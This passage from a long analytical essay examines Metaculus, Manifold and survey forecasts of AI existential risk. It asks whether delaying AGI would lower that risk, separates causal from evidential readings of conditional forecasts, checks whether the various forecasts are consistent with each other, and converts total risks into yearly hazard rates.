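P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃) = P(E₁) × P(E₂|E₁) × P(E₃|E₁ and E₂)

The conditions in the Metaculus questions are weaker than that. The last question covers a population collapse from any cause, and AI might well hunt down survivors whom a pandemic would miss, which would make 40% too low. But a "bad transition" on Metaculus is one in which widely held moral ideals do not guide the future, and such a world could be peaceful and full of people. The 75% chance of mass death is conditional on an AI catastrophe, so applying it to every bad transition probably makes the product too high. The product is also sensitive to forecast updates. With the 2025 medians of 50% and 22% for the last two probabilities and the other three unchanged,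 it drops from 3.6% to 1.3%.

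## Why early AGI is rated more dangerous, and whether delay would lower the risk

In November 2025 Metaculus showed a 50% risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and a 15% risk if it arrives after 2060. On a causal reading, early AGI is more dangerous because it leaves less time for safety work, so postponing it by a few decades would remove most of the danger. On an evidential reading, AGI's arrival by 2029 would suggest other things about the world, for example that AGI is cheap to build or that governments had done little to control it. Those facts may be what worries forecasters, and delay alone would not change them.

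### More time for safety work

The reasons Lifland gave for his own figures are causal. He divided his 50% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI according to how people succeed:

- 10 points: alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense precautions are enough. Lifland thought short timelines might hurt a little here.
- 20 points: researchers solve alignment mainly through hard technical work, with little help from governments and probably a lot from weaker AI systems. He expected extra years to help most here, partly because more people could join the field.
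- 20 points: the technical work succeeds because coordination slows AI development, which gives researchers a long time with systems that are useful to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. He was unsure whether extra years help here. They probably bring more warning shots, meaning accidents that alarm people without destroying them, but the companies in the lead by then may care less about alignment.

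He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", so his estimate of the risk falls only from 65% for the earliest arrival of AGI to 45% for the latest.

Most people who answered his poll thought that timing mattered more. Counting anyone with two accounts once, 37 people gave a risk both for AGI between 2025 and 2030 and for AGI after 2060. The median fell from 70% to 34%, and 35 of the 37 gave a lower risk for the later date. Kokotajlo went from 90% to 50%, and Katja Grace from 12% to 4%. The respondents came from the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, so the levels are weak evidence of wider opinion. But the risk fell with later dates within individual people's answers, so the pattern does not come only from pooling different people's answers for different date ranges.

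According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. He argued that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted development to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

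Larsen's point is about the length of the last stretch before superintelligence, not its date. Lifland had the same doubt about extra years in general, because a later AGI might leave researchers with less time to study strong systems. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also measures time this way. His plans range from ten years of lead time for safety work if countries cooperate closely, to one to three years if the US government secures them, to two to nine months if a single company has to rely on its lead over competitors. Metaculus puts an AGI that arrives in 2065 after a slow and cautious approach in the same row as one that arrives that year through a sudden breakthrough, although people may have had decades with systems close to AGI in the first case and only months in the second.

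### State risk and step risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) estimates the value of delay using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as humanity is vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single event that humanity faces once, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese argued that afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence is there to prevent further ones. Delay therefore lowers the step risk from AI if people use the time well, while other risks continue to accumulate.

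McAleese first estimated the risk if someone had created superintelligence in 2022. He thought it might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. For the low end, he used the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate, in *The Precipice*, of the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century, which already assumes a serious effort to prevent one. Since researchers had done some work by 2022, but not much, McAleese settled on 50%. He then guessed that each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

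For the state risks he used Ord's estimates per century: 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all other natural risks together. These add up to about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the one percentage point gained from a year of alignment work.

The comparison becomes a simple rule if we write h for the background risk per year and r(t) for the risk from launching superintelligence after t years. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

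(1 − h)ᵗ × (1 − r(t))

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises 1 − r(t), the chance of a safe launch, by a larger proportion than h. Bostrom attributes this condition to a 2021 model by Binder. On McAleese's figures, the first year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%, and the fiftieth raises it from 99% to 100%, a gain of about 1%. Both gains far exceed 0.003%, the value of h if state risks were the only other risks, so in that case humanity should wait the full fifty years.

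His case against delay rests on step risks from other technologies. Ord put existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks, or about 8% in total. If an aligned superintelligence arrives before these technologies mature, it can help humanity through them. If it arrives later, people have to survive them without its help and then face the step risk from AI. McAleese concluded that speeding up AI could reduce the total risk if the other step risks are larger than AI risk or growing, and that delay reduces it if they are small or shrinking.

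Under his numbers, waiting five years would slightly lower the total risk even if any delay, however short, exposed humanity to the whole 8%, which is the worst case for delay. An immediate launch has a 50% chance of going well. After five years, the chance of surviving the other technologies and then the launch is 91.6% × 55%, or 50.4%. But if AI risk starts at Ord's 10% and also takes fifty years to disappear, the delay has to last more than 41 years to lower the total risk. The argument for delay therefore depends heavily on how dangerous AI is now and how quickly research makes it safer, and McAleese called his estimates of both very uncertain.

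He also worried about a hardware overhang, an abundance of cheap computing power that nobody has yet used to build superintelligence. If chips kept improving during a delay, more organisations could afford to build it when the delay ended, including small ones without safety teams. They would be harder to monitor and more likely to race. Slowing chip development as well would avoid this, but chipmakers have strong reasons to resist. A long delay also gives relations between the great powers more time to break down, which could lead to war and end the cooperation that safety depends on.

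Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours less delay because he considers only the interests of people alive now, of whom 170,000 die every day. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. A launch with a risk of killing everyone as high as 97% would still raise the average. Bostrom assumes that delay can lower the risk of catastrophe, but he argues that people also die during the delay. When his model includes both effects, the best delay in most cases is less than ten years, and for many settings of the model he favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. His conclusion might not hold for anyone who counts future generations.

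McAleese's figure is one point a year, while the Metaculus risk of November 2025, measured between the midpoints of the arrival periods, falls by about three points a year between the late 2020s and the 2030s, by 0.8 points a year over the following fifteen years, and hardly at all after that. If delay itself causes this decline, safety research is about to achieve a great deal and will then achieve very little. This is possible, and McAleese considered that researchers might solve the easy problems first, which would produce a curve of roughly that shape. But forecasters could also produce it without any view about research, if they think that AGI by 2029 is a sign of a dangerous kind of world.

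### When the date is only a symptom

Imagine that there are two possible worlds, each with a probability of 50%. In one, AGI needs only cheap methods that many groups can copy, and it causes a catastrophe 60% of the time. In the other, AGI needs expensive methods that a few careful organisations control, and it causes one 10% of the time. Within each world, the date of arrival makes no difference to the risk. It does depend on the world, however. AGI arrives before 2030 in 80% of histories in the cheap world and 20% in the expensive one. Out of 100 histories, we would expect:

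| | AGI before 2030 | AGI in 2030 or later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap methods | 40 histories, 24 catastrophes | 10 histories, 6 catastrophes | 50 histories, 30 catastrophes |
| Expensive methods | 10 histories, 1 catastrophe | 40 histories, 4 catastrophes | 50 histories, 5 catastrophes |
| Both | 50 histories, 25 catastrophes | 50 histories, 10 catastrophes | 100 histories, 35 catastrophes |

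A forecaster who knew all this would correctly put the risk at 25 in 50, or 50%, for AGI before 2030 and at 10 in 50, or 20%, for AGI later. If a treaty prevented anyone from building AGI before 2030 and changed nothing else, AGI would come later in all 100 histories, but 35 would still end in catastrophe. Someone who took the 20% as the risk after a delay would wrongly expect the treaty to prevent 15 of those catastrophes.

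The treaty would also change the conditional forecast. Late arrival was a sign of the expensive world before the treaty, but under the treaty AGI arrives late in both worlds. The date then no longer distinguishes them, and the risk given late arrival rises from 20% to 35%. The Metaculus forecasts for late AGI likewise depend on why forecasters expect it to be late, so the risk may be quite different if someone deliberately postpones it.

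Real forecasters have several reasons to treat early AGI as a sign of conditions that make catastrophe more likely. Rapid progress up to AGI suggests that superintelligence may follow quickly, leaving little time to correct mistakes. Weak regulation could both bring AGI forward and make accidents more likely. Political will may be a related common cause, since in Greenblatt's plans it determines how much lead time people have for safety work. A world with enough will to secure ten years would probably also be careful in other ways, whereas a chip shortage would delay AGI without making people more careful.

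A common cause can also hide the benefits of delay. If governments slow AI down only after frightening accidents, late AGI is evidence that the technology is dangerous. Forecasters would then rate late AGI as riskier than if governments had slowed development for unrelated reasons, and the gap between the conditional forecasts for early and late AGI would understate how much delay lowers the risk.

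### What conditional markets reveal about causes

The same problem arises for anyone who wants to use conditional prices to make decisions. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces that idea to an article he published in 1999. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each choice, and Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight (2022), uses a war market to show that a gap between conditional forecasts may not measure a causal effect. Traders gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their other prices implied 5.4% if it did not. The declaration might lead to clashes that escalate. It might also reveal that NATO's leaders are aggressive and likely to take other risky steps, in which case much of the gap would remain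 even if the zone itself were harmless. Anders_H made the general point on LessWrong in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) puts the objection in the notation of causal inference, which distinguishes the ordinary conditional P(A|B) from P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone intervenes to bring B about. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself has little effect. A forecaster who knew only someone's vitamin D level would be right to use the 56% figure, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to take vitamin D pills.

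Dynomight also argued that letting the market make the decision does not help. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and cancel the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B. If others discover that coin B always lands tails, its price will fall and the bets on it will be cancelled, but if it always lands heads, the buyers will collect. Bolton Bailey tried a version of this with real traders, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed, and they did bid coin B well above coin A at first.

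Hanson accepted that the price was misleading in this case. He said the error arises when traders set a price, new information appears, and somebody then uses that information to decide. In *Decision Selection Bias* he suggested making the decision at a known moment, letting people with inside information trade, and rejecting at random about 5% of the changes the market would have approved. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply on LessWrong, proposed making a random choice one time in a thousand and cancelling the bets the rest of the time. Traders would then have to price the effect of the choice itself, because nothing else influences a random choice. Commenters objected that few people would research a bet with a 99.9% chance of cancellation unless the winnings were enormous. One pointed out that the method needs a decision maker who agrees to it, so it can't estimate, for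 example, what would happen if Apple sued the commenter.

The problem is worse for AGI forecasts than for the lawsuit, because no single person decides when AGI arrives. The timing also matches the sequence Hanson warns about. Forecasters enter a probability in 2026, researchers then learn more about how dangerous the systems are, and companies and governments decide whether to go ahead. If developers hold back systems that look dangerous, the AGI that arrives will tend to have looked safe. As with coin B, the condition then excludes some of the worst cases, so the conditional risk is lower than the risk of building AGI regardless of what the tests show.

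### Asking the same people about dates and risk

A survey in February 2026 allows a comparison between people with different timelines. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, 59 people who agreed to share their answers estimated the date by which there would be a 50% chance of AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median date was 2033 and the median risk was 25%, with a mean of 34%.

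People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. The correlation may be weak partly because the timelines were so similar. Half of the respondents chose a date between 2031 and 2036, while their risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Even if they all believed that risk falls with later AGI as steeply as it does on Metaculus, a five-year difference could not explain much of that range.

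The correlation can't show whether delay would lower the risk either. People who think an early AGI is more dangerous and expect one soon should, by the law of total probability, give a higher overall risk. But a single belief, such as that current methods will scale quickly to systems nobody understands, could lead someone to give both a short timeline and a high risk. The sample is also skewed, because people who think AGI is far away or harmless are less likely to attend such a meeting.

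*Prediction Thread*, a poll on LessWrong, asked readers for the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe if AGI is developed before 2100, and again if it is developed on 1 January 2030. Further questions kept the 2030 date but varied the developer (a large technology company, the US government or military, or a university group) or the method, such as a new paradigm in machine learning. Because the date is the same in these questions, differences between the answers show how much risk a reader attaches to circumstances that an early date might merely signal. But those circumstances can also be evidence of other conditions. For instance, if the US military builds the first AGI, relations with China may already be very bad.

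The thread also included two questions of a different form, about how much the risk would fall if someone donated $10 billion or $1 trillion that day on the advice of a leading alignment researcher. Readers answering these estimate only the effect of the donation, which isn't evidence of anything else about the world. The thread had no similar question about the effect of a delay.

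## Do the forecasts add up? Implied total risk against the direct forecasts

Metaculus's forecasts of catastrophe risk conditional on AGI's arrival date may not show what delay would achieve, but weighting them by the timeline forecast and adding them up gives the total risk of existential catastrophe from AGI that the community's forecasts imply. That total is about 35% with figures from early 2025 and about 30% with figures from that autumn. The direct forecasts that autumn were 2% for near-extinction and 1% for extinction.

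### Multiplying out the Metaculus figures

The weights come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020). In February 2025 the community gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026, 50% by 4 April 2030 and 75% by 18 April 2038. 1 January 2030 is 93% of the way from the first date to the second. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the chance of AGI before 2030 is 25% + 0.93 × 25%, or about 48%.

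Metaculus displayed only one figure beyond April 2038, a 1.7% chance of a date after 2199, so the timing of the last quarter of the probability is partly a guess. If the cumulative curve flattens steadily, the chance of AGI is about 78% by 2040, 91% by 2060 and 96% by 2100. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the weight for each arrival period.

By late October 2025 the three dates had moved to 13 October 2028, June 2033 and June 2045, according to the related questions listed beside Anthony's (2020) question on weakly general AI. The same steps then give 32% before 2030, 64% by 2040, 88% by 2060 and 96% by 2100. The table multiplies each set of weights by the conditional risks closest to it in date.

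| AGI arrives | Weight, Feb 2025 | Risk, early 2025 | Product | Weight, Oct 2025 | Risk, Nov 2025 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 48% | 50% | 24.0% | 32% | 50% | 16.0% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 30% | 29% | 8.7% | 32% | 28% | 9.0% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 13% | 12% | 1.6% | 24% | 16% | 3.8% |
| 2060 to 2099 | 5% | 8% | 0.4% | 8% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Not before 2100 | 4% | – | 0 | 4% | – | 0 |
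| Total | 100% | | 34.7% | 100% | | 30.0% |

The last row adds nothing to the total because the conditional question covers only the risk from AGI. The guesses about late dates have little effect on the total, which would be 27% if the whole last quarter of the October curve fell after 2100 and 31% if it all fell before 2060.

Combining the November risks with the August 2025 Metaculus curve, which had a median of July 2032, gives an implied total of 32%. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, which is between the August and October 2025 medians. Unless the shape of the curve has changed a good deal since 2025, the implied total is still around 30%.

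The weakest input is the 50% risk for AGI in the late 2020s, because 50% is also where the slider starts. If the true figure were 28%, the same as for the 2030s, the total would drop to 23%. If AGI before 2030 carried no risk, the remaining rows would still add up to 14%.

Changing the weights can't bring the total down to the direct forecasts either. The lowest risk in any row of Metaculus's November figures is 15%, so with those figures a total of 1% would require AGI to have less than a 7% chance of arriving this century, whereas the same community gave it a 75% chance of arriving by June 2045.

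### Catastrophe that leaves people alive

A total of 30% for existential catastrophe is compatible with the 1% for extinction on jzima's question, because existential catastrophe also includes outcomes other than extinction. Anyone who accepts both numbers must believe that at most one in 30 existential catastrophes from AGI would kill everyone before 2100. If the 1% is a rounded 1.4%, the limit is about one in 21.

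Most people would also have to survive most of these catastrophes. In early 2025 a LessWrong post estimated the chance that AI will cause a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, at some point this century. It multiplied two forecasts from Metaculus' Ragnarök series, a 33% chance of such a fall from any cause and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if it happened:

0.33 × 0.40 = 13.2%

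The post rightly calls this very uncertain. Multiplying the lower-quartile forecasts on the two questions, 14% and 15%, gives 2%, while multiplying the upper-quartile forecasts gives 39%.

Multiplying the November 2025 medians, 35% and 27%, gives 9.5%. Combining this with the early-2025 forecast of a 50% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people gives 4.7% for that outcome. These products and the direct forecasts can be compared with the implied total of 30%.

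| Outcome before 2100 | Probability | Largest possible share of the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a population fall of at least 10% within five years | 9.5% | 32% |
| AI causes a fall of at least 95% | 4.7% | 16% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2% | 7% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 3% |

So at least two thirds of the existential catastrophes would have to kill less than 10% of humanity, or kill people too slowly for the population to fall by 10% in any five years.

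Extinctions after 2100 seem to explain little of the gap, even though the arrival-date question runs to 2125 and the extinction question stops at 2100. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300, when* (2022) gives a rough idea of how many would come too late to count. When it had 66 forecasters, they put a quarter of the probability after January 2101, and by November 2025 the forecast had shifted earlier, with a quarter after 2084. If a quarter of AI extinctions come after 2100, the 1% rises only to about 1.3%. Cutting the 30% by a quarter instead leaves more than 22%.

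An existential catastrophe could leave nearly everyone alive. A small group might use obedient AI systems to hold power permanently, or AI systems might take control themselves and leave people without any say in the future. Metaculus forecasters seem to worry about outcomes like these. Around 2023 they gave a 50% chance of a bad transition to superintelligence, which need not kill anyone, but only a 1.4% chance of extinction by 2100.

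But it is much harder to find anyone who argues that such outcomes make up two thirds of the risk, let alone 29 in 30. The Manifold commenter who quoted those figures mentioned bad outcomes short of extinction as a theoretical possibility, and still thought the forecasts were incompatible. Surveys don't help settle this. A 2023 survey of AI experts combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question, and the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders did much the same, so neither gives the share of the risk that comes from each outcome.

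Some readers also take the arrival-date question to be about mass death. In March 2024, someone collecting Metaculus forecasts for a calculator of long-term risks listed a chance of about 48% that AGI would arrive by 2100 and kill more than 95% of people. The number apparently came from the arrival-date question, and the same list gave 2% for extinction. Existential catastrophe can include outcomes other than mass death, so a high forecast for it can be consistent with a low forecast for mass death. For anyone who treats the two as the same, the forecasts conflict, because a 30% chance that AGI kills 95% of people contradicts the Ragnarök forecasts, which put that outcome at 4.7%.

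### From a population collapse to extinction

In about 2024, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mismatch on Metaculus while looking for a forecast of existential risk to rely on. The platform's forecasts seemed to disagree by more than a factor of ten. The chance of extinction before 2100 stood at 0.3%. The Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100 using the Community Prediction, and a 3.66% chance using the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records and corrected for their past errors. The risks by arrival date ran from 50% down to 9.3%. The writer thought these might be consistent with the Ragnarök figures but were "definitely not consistent" with 0.3%.

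A reply pointed out that these are different questions. By then the extinction forecast was 0.5% and the Ragnarök questions implied 3.5% for a fall of 95% or more. Everyone who goes extinct first passes through such a fall, so the two forecasts fit together if

P(extinction | 95% fall) = 0.5% / 3.5% ≈ 14%

The person who wrote the reply did not hold this view, and said only that it involved no contradiction. That is correct for the two forecasts alone. However, Metaculus also has a question on whether humanity would go extinct within twenty years of the population falling below 400 million, about 5% of those now alive. That forecast stood at 40% around 2023 and 22% in autumn 2025.

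If the chance of extinction given the fall is 22%, a 3.5% chance of the fall implies about a 0.8% chance of extinction, compared with the direct forecast of 0.5%. The three forecasts could still be consistent if about a third of the extinctions came after 2100. But in early 2025 the median date for a global catastrophe, if one happens this century, was between 2035 and 2037, and twenty years after that is still the 2050s. Forecasters therefore left little room for late extinctions, so the three forecasts are hard to reconcile. If the chance of extinction given the fall is 40%, the implied chance of extinction is 1.4%, nearly three times the direct forecast.

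Another Metaculus forecast supports the idea that humanity would usually survive a collapse and recover. In March 2024, it gave a 69% chance that if the world population fell below 400 million before 2100, it would exceed a billion again by 3000. That leaves at most a 31% chance of extinction after such a collapse, which is consistent with the later 22% but not the earlier 40%.

The more recent figures fit together better. Multiplying the November 2025 forecasts for a population fall of at least 10%, AI as the cause, a fall of at least 95%, and extinction after that gives

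0.35 × 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.22 ≈ 1.0%

This matches the 1% on jzima's question, but the match is less impressive than it looks because the 50% dates from early 2025, the 22% applies to a collapse from any cause, and the product covers only extinctions caused by AI, which leaves almost no probability for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Even so, the forecasts in the Ragnarök series and on the extinction question are now roughly consistent, and together they imply that AI might kill a great many people but is unlikely to kill everyone.

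lbiii's forecast of 2% for a population below 5,000 lies between the 4.7% and the 1%, as it should. Whether so small a population could survive is another matter. The LessWrong post that multiplied the Ragnarök forecasts cited a review of published estimates of how many individuals a species needs to survive in the wild, with a median of 4,169 across species. By that standard most groups of fewer than 5,000 people would probably die out, especially if they were scattered. The post noted that survivors might avoid inbreeding by editing their DNA, if they still had the technology. A forecaster who finds this far-fetched should put the two probabilities closer together than 2% and 1%, which rounding allows.

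The Manifold commenter's chain of forecasts has also come closer to the extinction question. It gave 3.6% for extinction this decade when Metaculus showed 1.4% for extinction by 2100. Those forecasts are inconsistent, since extinction this decade would also be extinction by 2100. The chain's steps did not condition on each other properly, so multiplying them may have caused the inconsistency. In June 2026 Metaculus members gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by 11 November 2026 and a 50% chance by 23 June 2028, which implies about 27% by the start of 2027, where the chain had 50%. With that update, the 2025 medians for the last two steps and the other two inputs unchanged, the chain now gives 0.7%.

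### Extinction within five years of AGI

The wider meaning of existential catastrophe offers no escape in a test that uses extinction on both sides. will_aldred's question supplies the conditional forecast. Let A be the arrival of AGI before 2095, F the extinction of humanity within five years of AGI, and E extinction before 2100. If A and F both happen, the five years end before 2100, so E happens as well. Therefore

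P(E) ≥ P(A) × P(F|A)

In early 2025 forecasters gave F a 7% chance once AGI arrives. The February 2025 curve puts AGI before 2095 at about 95%. Allowing for the guesswork in the tail and using 90%, we get

P(E) ≥ 0.90 × 7% = 6.3%

If we use only the 75% that Metaculus displayed for April 2038, the lower bound is still 5.3%. The extinction question stood at 2% in March 2024 and 1% in November 2025, and nothing suggests that it came near 5% in between. No one can consistently hold all of these forecasts.

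The 7% covers AGI at any date, while P(F|A) covers only AGI before 2095. The two probabilities could differ widely only if an AGI that arrives at the very end of the century or later is nearly certain to kill everyone within five years. A forecaster who puts 15% or less on existential catastrophe from a late AGI can't consistently believe that.

The question's closing date is a better explanation for the gap, because on a strict reading only AGI that arrives before 2031 counts. On the February 2025 curve, AGI had about a 52% chance of arriving that early, which lowers the floor to 3.6% (52% of 7%). That is still well above 2%.

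The 7% is also hard to reconcile with lbiii's question, which stood at 2% at the time. If extinction within five years of AGI has a chance of about 6% and AI has only a 2% chance of reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, about two thirds of that 6% must come from causes other than AI. lbiii's question counts only events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year, so it excludes a nuclear war that would have started anyway. But it is hard to see why such wars should cluster in the five years after AGI and kill everyone.

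By late October 2025 the five-year forecast had fallen to 2%, and the floor fell with it:

P(E) ≥ 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%

This still exceeds the 1% on jzima's question, but the 2% and the 1% are both rounded. If the 2% stands for 1.5% and the 1% for just under 1.5%, the floor is 1.43% and the forecasts are consistent. All other routes to extinction, including nuclear war, pandemics and any AI that takes longer than five years, would then have to total less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled general forecasters estimated and debated such risks, the skilled forecasters also put extinction by 2100 at 1%, but attributed only 0.38 percentage points of it to AI.

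If the closing date is read strictly, the forecasts fit together. The October curve put the chance of AGI before 2031 at about 37%, and 37% of 2% is 0.7%, which leaves some room for other causes within the 1%.

The tournament's domain experts were far more worried than its general forecasters, and put extinction by 2100 at about 6%. Someone who shared their view could have accepted the 7% from early 2025 with hardly any adjustment, because that figure was untenable only when paired with 1%.

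### The same arithmetic on Manifold

Manifold's traders expect AGI sooner and rate extinction as much more likely than Metaculus members do, but their prices have a similar problem. In early 2025 the markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%, and "Doom if AGI by 2040?" stood at 45%. If doom means that AI kills everyone before 2100, the probability of AGI by 2040 can be at most

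12.5% / 45% ≈ 28%

Manifold also has a separate AGI market for each year. In April 2025, *Will we get AGI before 2032?* listed AGI before 2040 at 80%. In June, *Will we get AGI before 2036?* listed it at 79%, nearly three times the maximum.

The prices from 2026 give almost the same result. In April Manifold still showed 45% for doom, and in May its market on AGI and longevity implied a 76% chance of AGI by 2040. In June *Markets by James Dillard*, a list of one user's Manifold markets, showed 14% for AI wiping out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders. Multiplying 76% by 45% gives 34%, and the cap on AGI by 2040 rises only to 31%.

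The three prices can be consistent if "doom", which has no fixed meaning, includes outcomes that leave survivors. Such outcomes would have to make up at least 20 of the 34 points. The longevity market makes this harder to believe. Its traders gave a 20% chance that AGI exists by 2040 and turns out to be unaligned, so at least 14 of the 34 points would have to come from AGI that people had not found to be unaligned by 2040. Some of those points could come from people misusing AGI, or from systems that turn against people after 2040.

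It makes more sense to use the heavily traded market to correct the lightly traded one. With extinction by AI at 14% and AGI by 2040 at 76%, the chance of extinction given AGI by 2040 can be at most 14 / 76, or about 18%. The 45% forecast has hardly moved in over a year, while 814 people have traded on the 14% one. The 14% may still be wrong, because extinction markets reward YES buyers so poorly, but many people have had the chance to correct it.

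Other Manifold prices are consistent with each other. In April 2025 traders gave superintelligence before 2030 a 24% chance, and a few months earlier they had put the chance of extinction at 32% if it arrives by then. Multiplying the two gives a 7.7% chance of both, which is below the 12% to 13% for extinction by 2100. The remaining five points or so, spread over the other 76% of cases, imply a risk of roughly 6% if superintelligence comes later or never.

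The yearly AGI markets also contain contradictions that are visible without a conditional forecast. In April 2025, AGI before 2032 stood at 69% and AGI before 2033 at 68%, although anything that happens before 2032 also happens before 2033. A trader could buy 100 NO shares on 2032 for 31 mana and 100 YES shares on 2033 for 68. The trade would cost 99 mana and return 200 if AGI arrived during 2032 and 100 otherwise. A certain profit of one mana is little reward for waiting up to eight years, so a one-point error can last a long time. This one was gone by June 2025, when the prices were 71% and 72%.

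Earlier that year, a set of thinly traded markets put the chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people in a disaster before 2029 at 56%, and the chance of it killing at least 1,000 at 55%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. One-point errors like this come from thin trading and aren't evidence of what traders believe. The gap between 34% and 14% is twenty times as large.

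### Which forecasts fit together

Forecasts marked as strained in the table do not contradict each other, but holding them all requires an unusual belief.

| Forecasts | What the arithmetic requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| elifland, 2022: risks of 45% to 65% by arrival period, about 50% in total | The weighted sum is 50.45% | Coherent |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025: 30% implied existential catastrophe, 1% extinction | At most one catastrophe in 30 kills everyone by 2100 | Strained |
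| The same 30%, read as AGI killing 95% of people, and 4.7% from the Ragnarök series | 30% would have to be no more than 4.7% | Contradictory |
| Metaculus, 2025: Ragnarök chain to extinction, 1% extinction | The chain gives 1.0% | Coherent, with little room for causes other than AI |
| Metaculus, about 2024: 3.5% for a 95% fall, 0.5% extinction | 14% of such falls end in extinction | Coherent alone, strained beside the 22% forecast |
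| Metaculus, autumn 2025: AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people 2%, extinction 1% | Some people survive in at least half of the collapses, or in fewer with rounding | Coherent |
| Metaculus, early 2025: extinction within five years of AGI 7%, extinction by 2100 1% to 2% | Extinction by 2100 is at least 5% | Contradictory |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025: the same pair at 2% and 1% | Rounding must help, and other causes must add almost nothing | Strained |
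| Manifold, spring 2026: doom given AGI by 2040 45%, AGI by 2040 76%, AI extinction by 2100 14% | At least 20 of 34 points are dooms with survivors | Strained, or contradictory if doom means extinction |
| Manifold, early 2025: extinction given superintelligence by 2030 32%, superintelligence by 2030 24%, AI extinction by 2100 12% to 13% | Extinction by 2100 is at least 7.7% | Coherent |
| Manifold, April 2025: AGI before 2032 69%, before 2033 68% | The later date needs the higher price | Contradictory by one point |

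## The implied risk per year

Two forecasts with the same total risk of catastrophe can imply very different futures. A 50% risk from AGI might mean a few extremely dangerous years followed by safety, or a small risk each year until 2100. Converting the totals into risk per year separates these cases and makes a five-year forecast comparable with one that runs to the end of the century.

### From a total to a yearly rate

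The hazard rate, h, is the risk per year given that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. Suppose it is constant, and divide each year into n equal slices, each with a risk of h/n. To get through T years, humanity has to get through nT slices in a row, and the chance of that is (1 − h/n)^(nT). As the slices get thinner, this approaches e^(−hT). If P is the total probability of catastrophe over the T years, then 1 − P = e^(−hT), and therefore

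h = −ln(1 − P) / T

When the total risk P is small, the hazard rate is almost the same as P divided by T, but the difference grows with P. A 50% risk over five years gives a hazard rate of 13.9% a year, not 10%, because the risk in later years applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. If none has happened by the start of one of those years, the chance of one during that year is 1 − e^(−0.139), or about 13%. Below a few per cent, the hazard rate and this one-year chance are practically equal.

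The same reasoning gives the average rate between two deadlines. If the probability of catastrophe is P₁ by year T₁ and P₂ by the later year T₂, then

h = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / (T₂ − T₁)

If P₂ is smaller than P₁, the rate is negative, which is impossible. If humanity is extinct by 2030, it is also extinct by 2060, so extinction by the later date must be at least as likely.

### Risk per year since AGI arrived

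The yearly risk depends on when the count starts. Risk per year since AGI covers only the years after AGI arrives, while risk per calendar year starts today and includes years in which AGI may not exist. Someone who expects a 13% risk in each of the first five years after AGI is not predicting a 13% risk for 2027, because AGI probably won't have arrived by then.

These are the rates since AGI, assuming for the long period that AGI arrives at the start of 2030.

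| Metaculus forecast | Total | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe after AGI in the late 2020s, November 2025, if all the risk falls in five years | 50% | 5 years | 13.9% |
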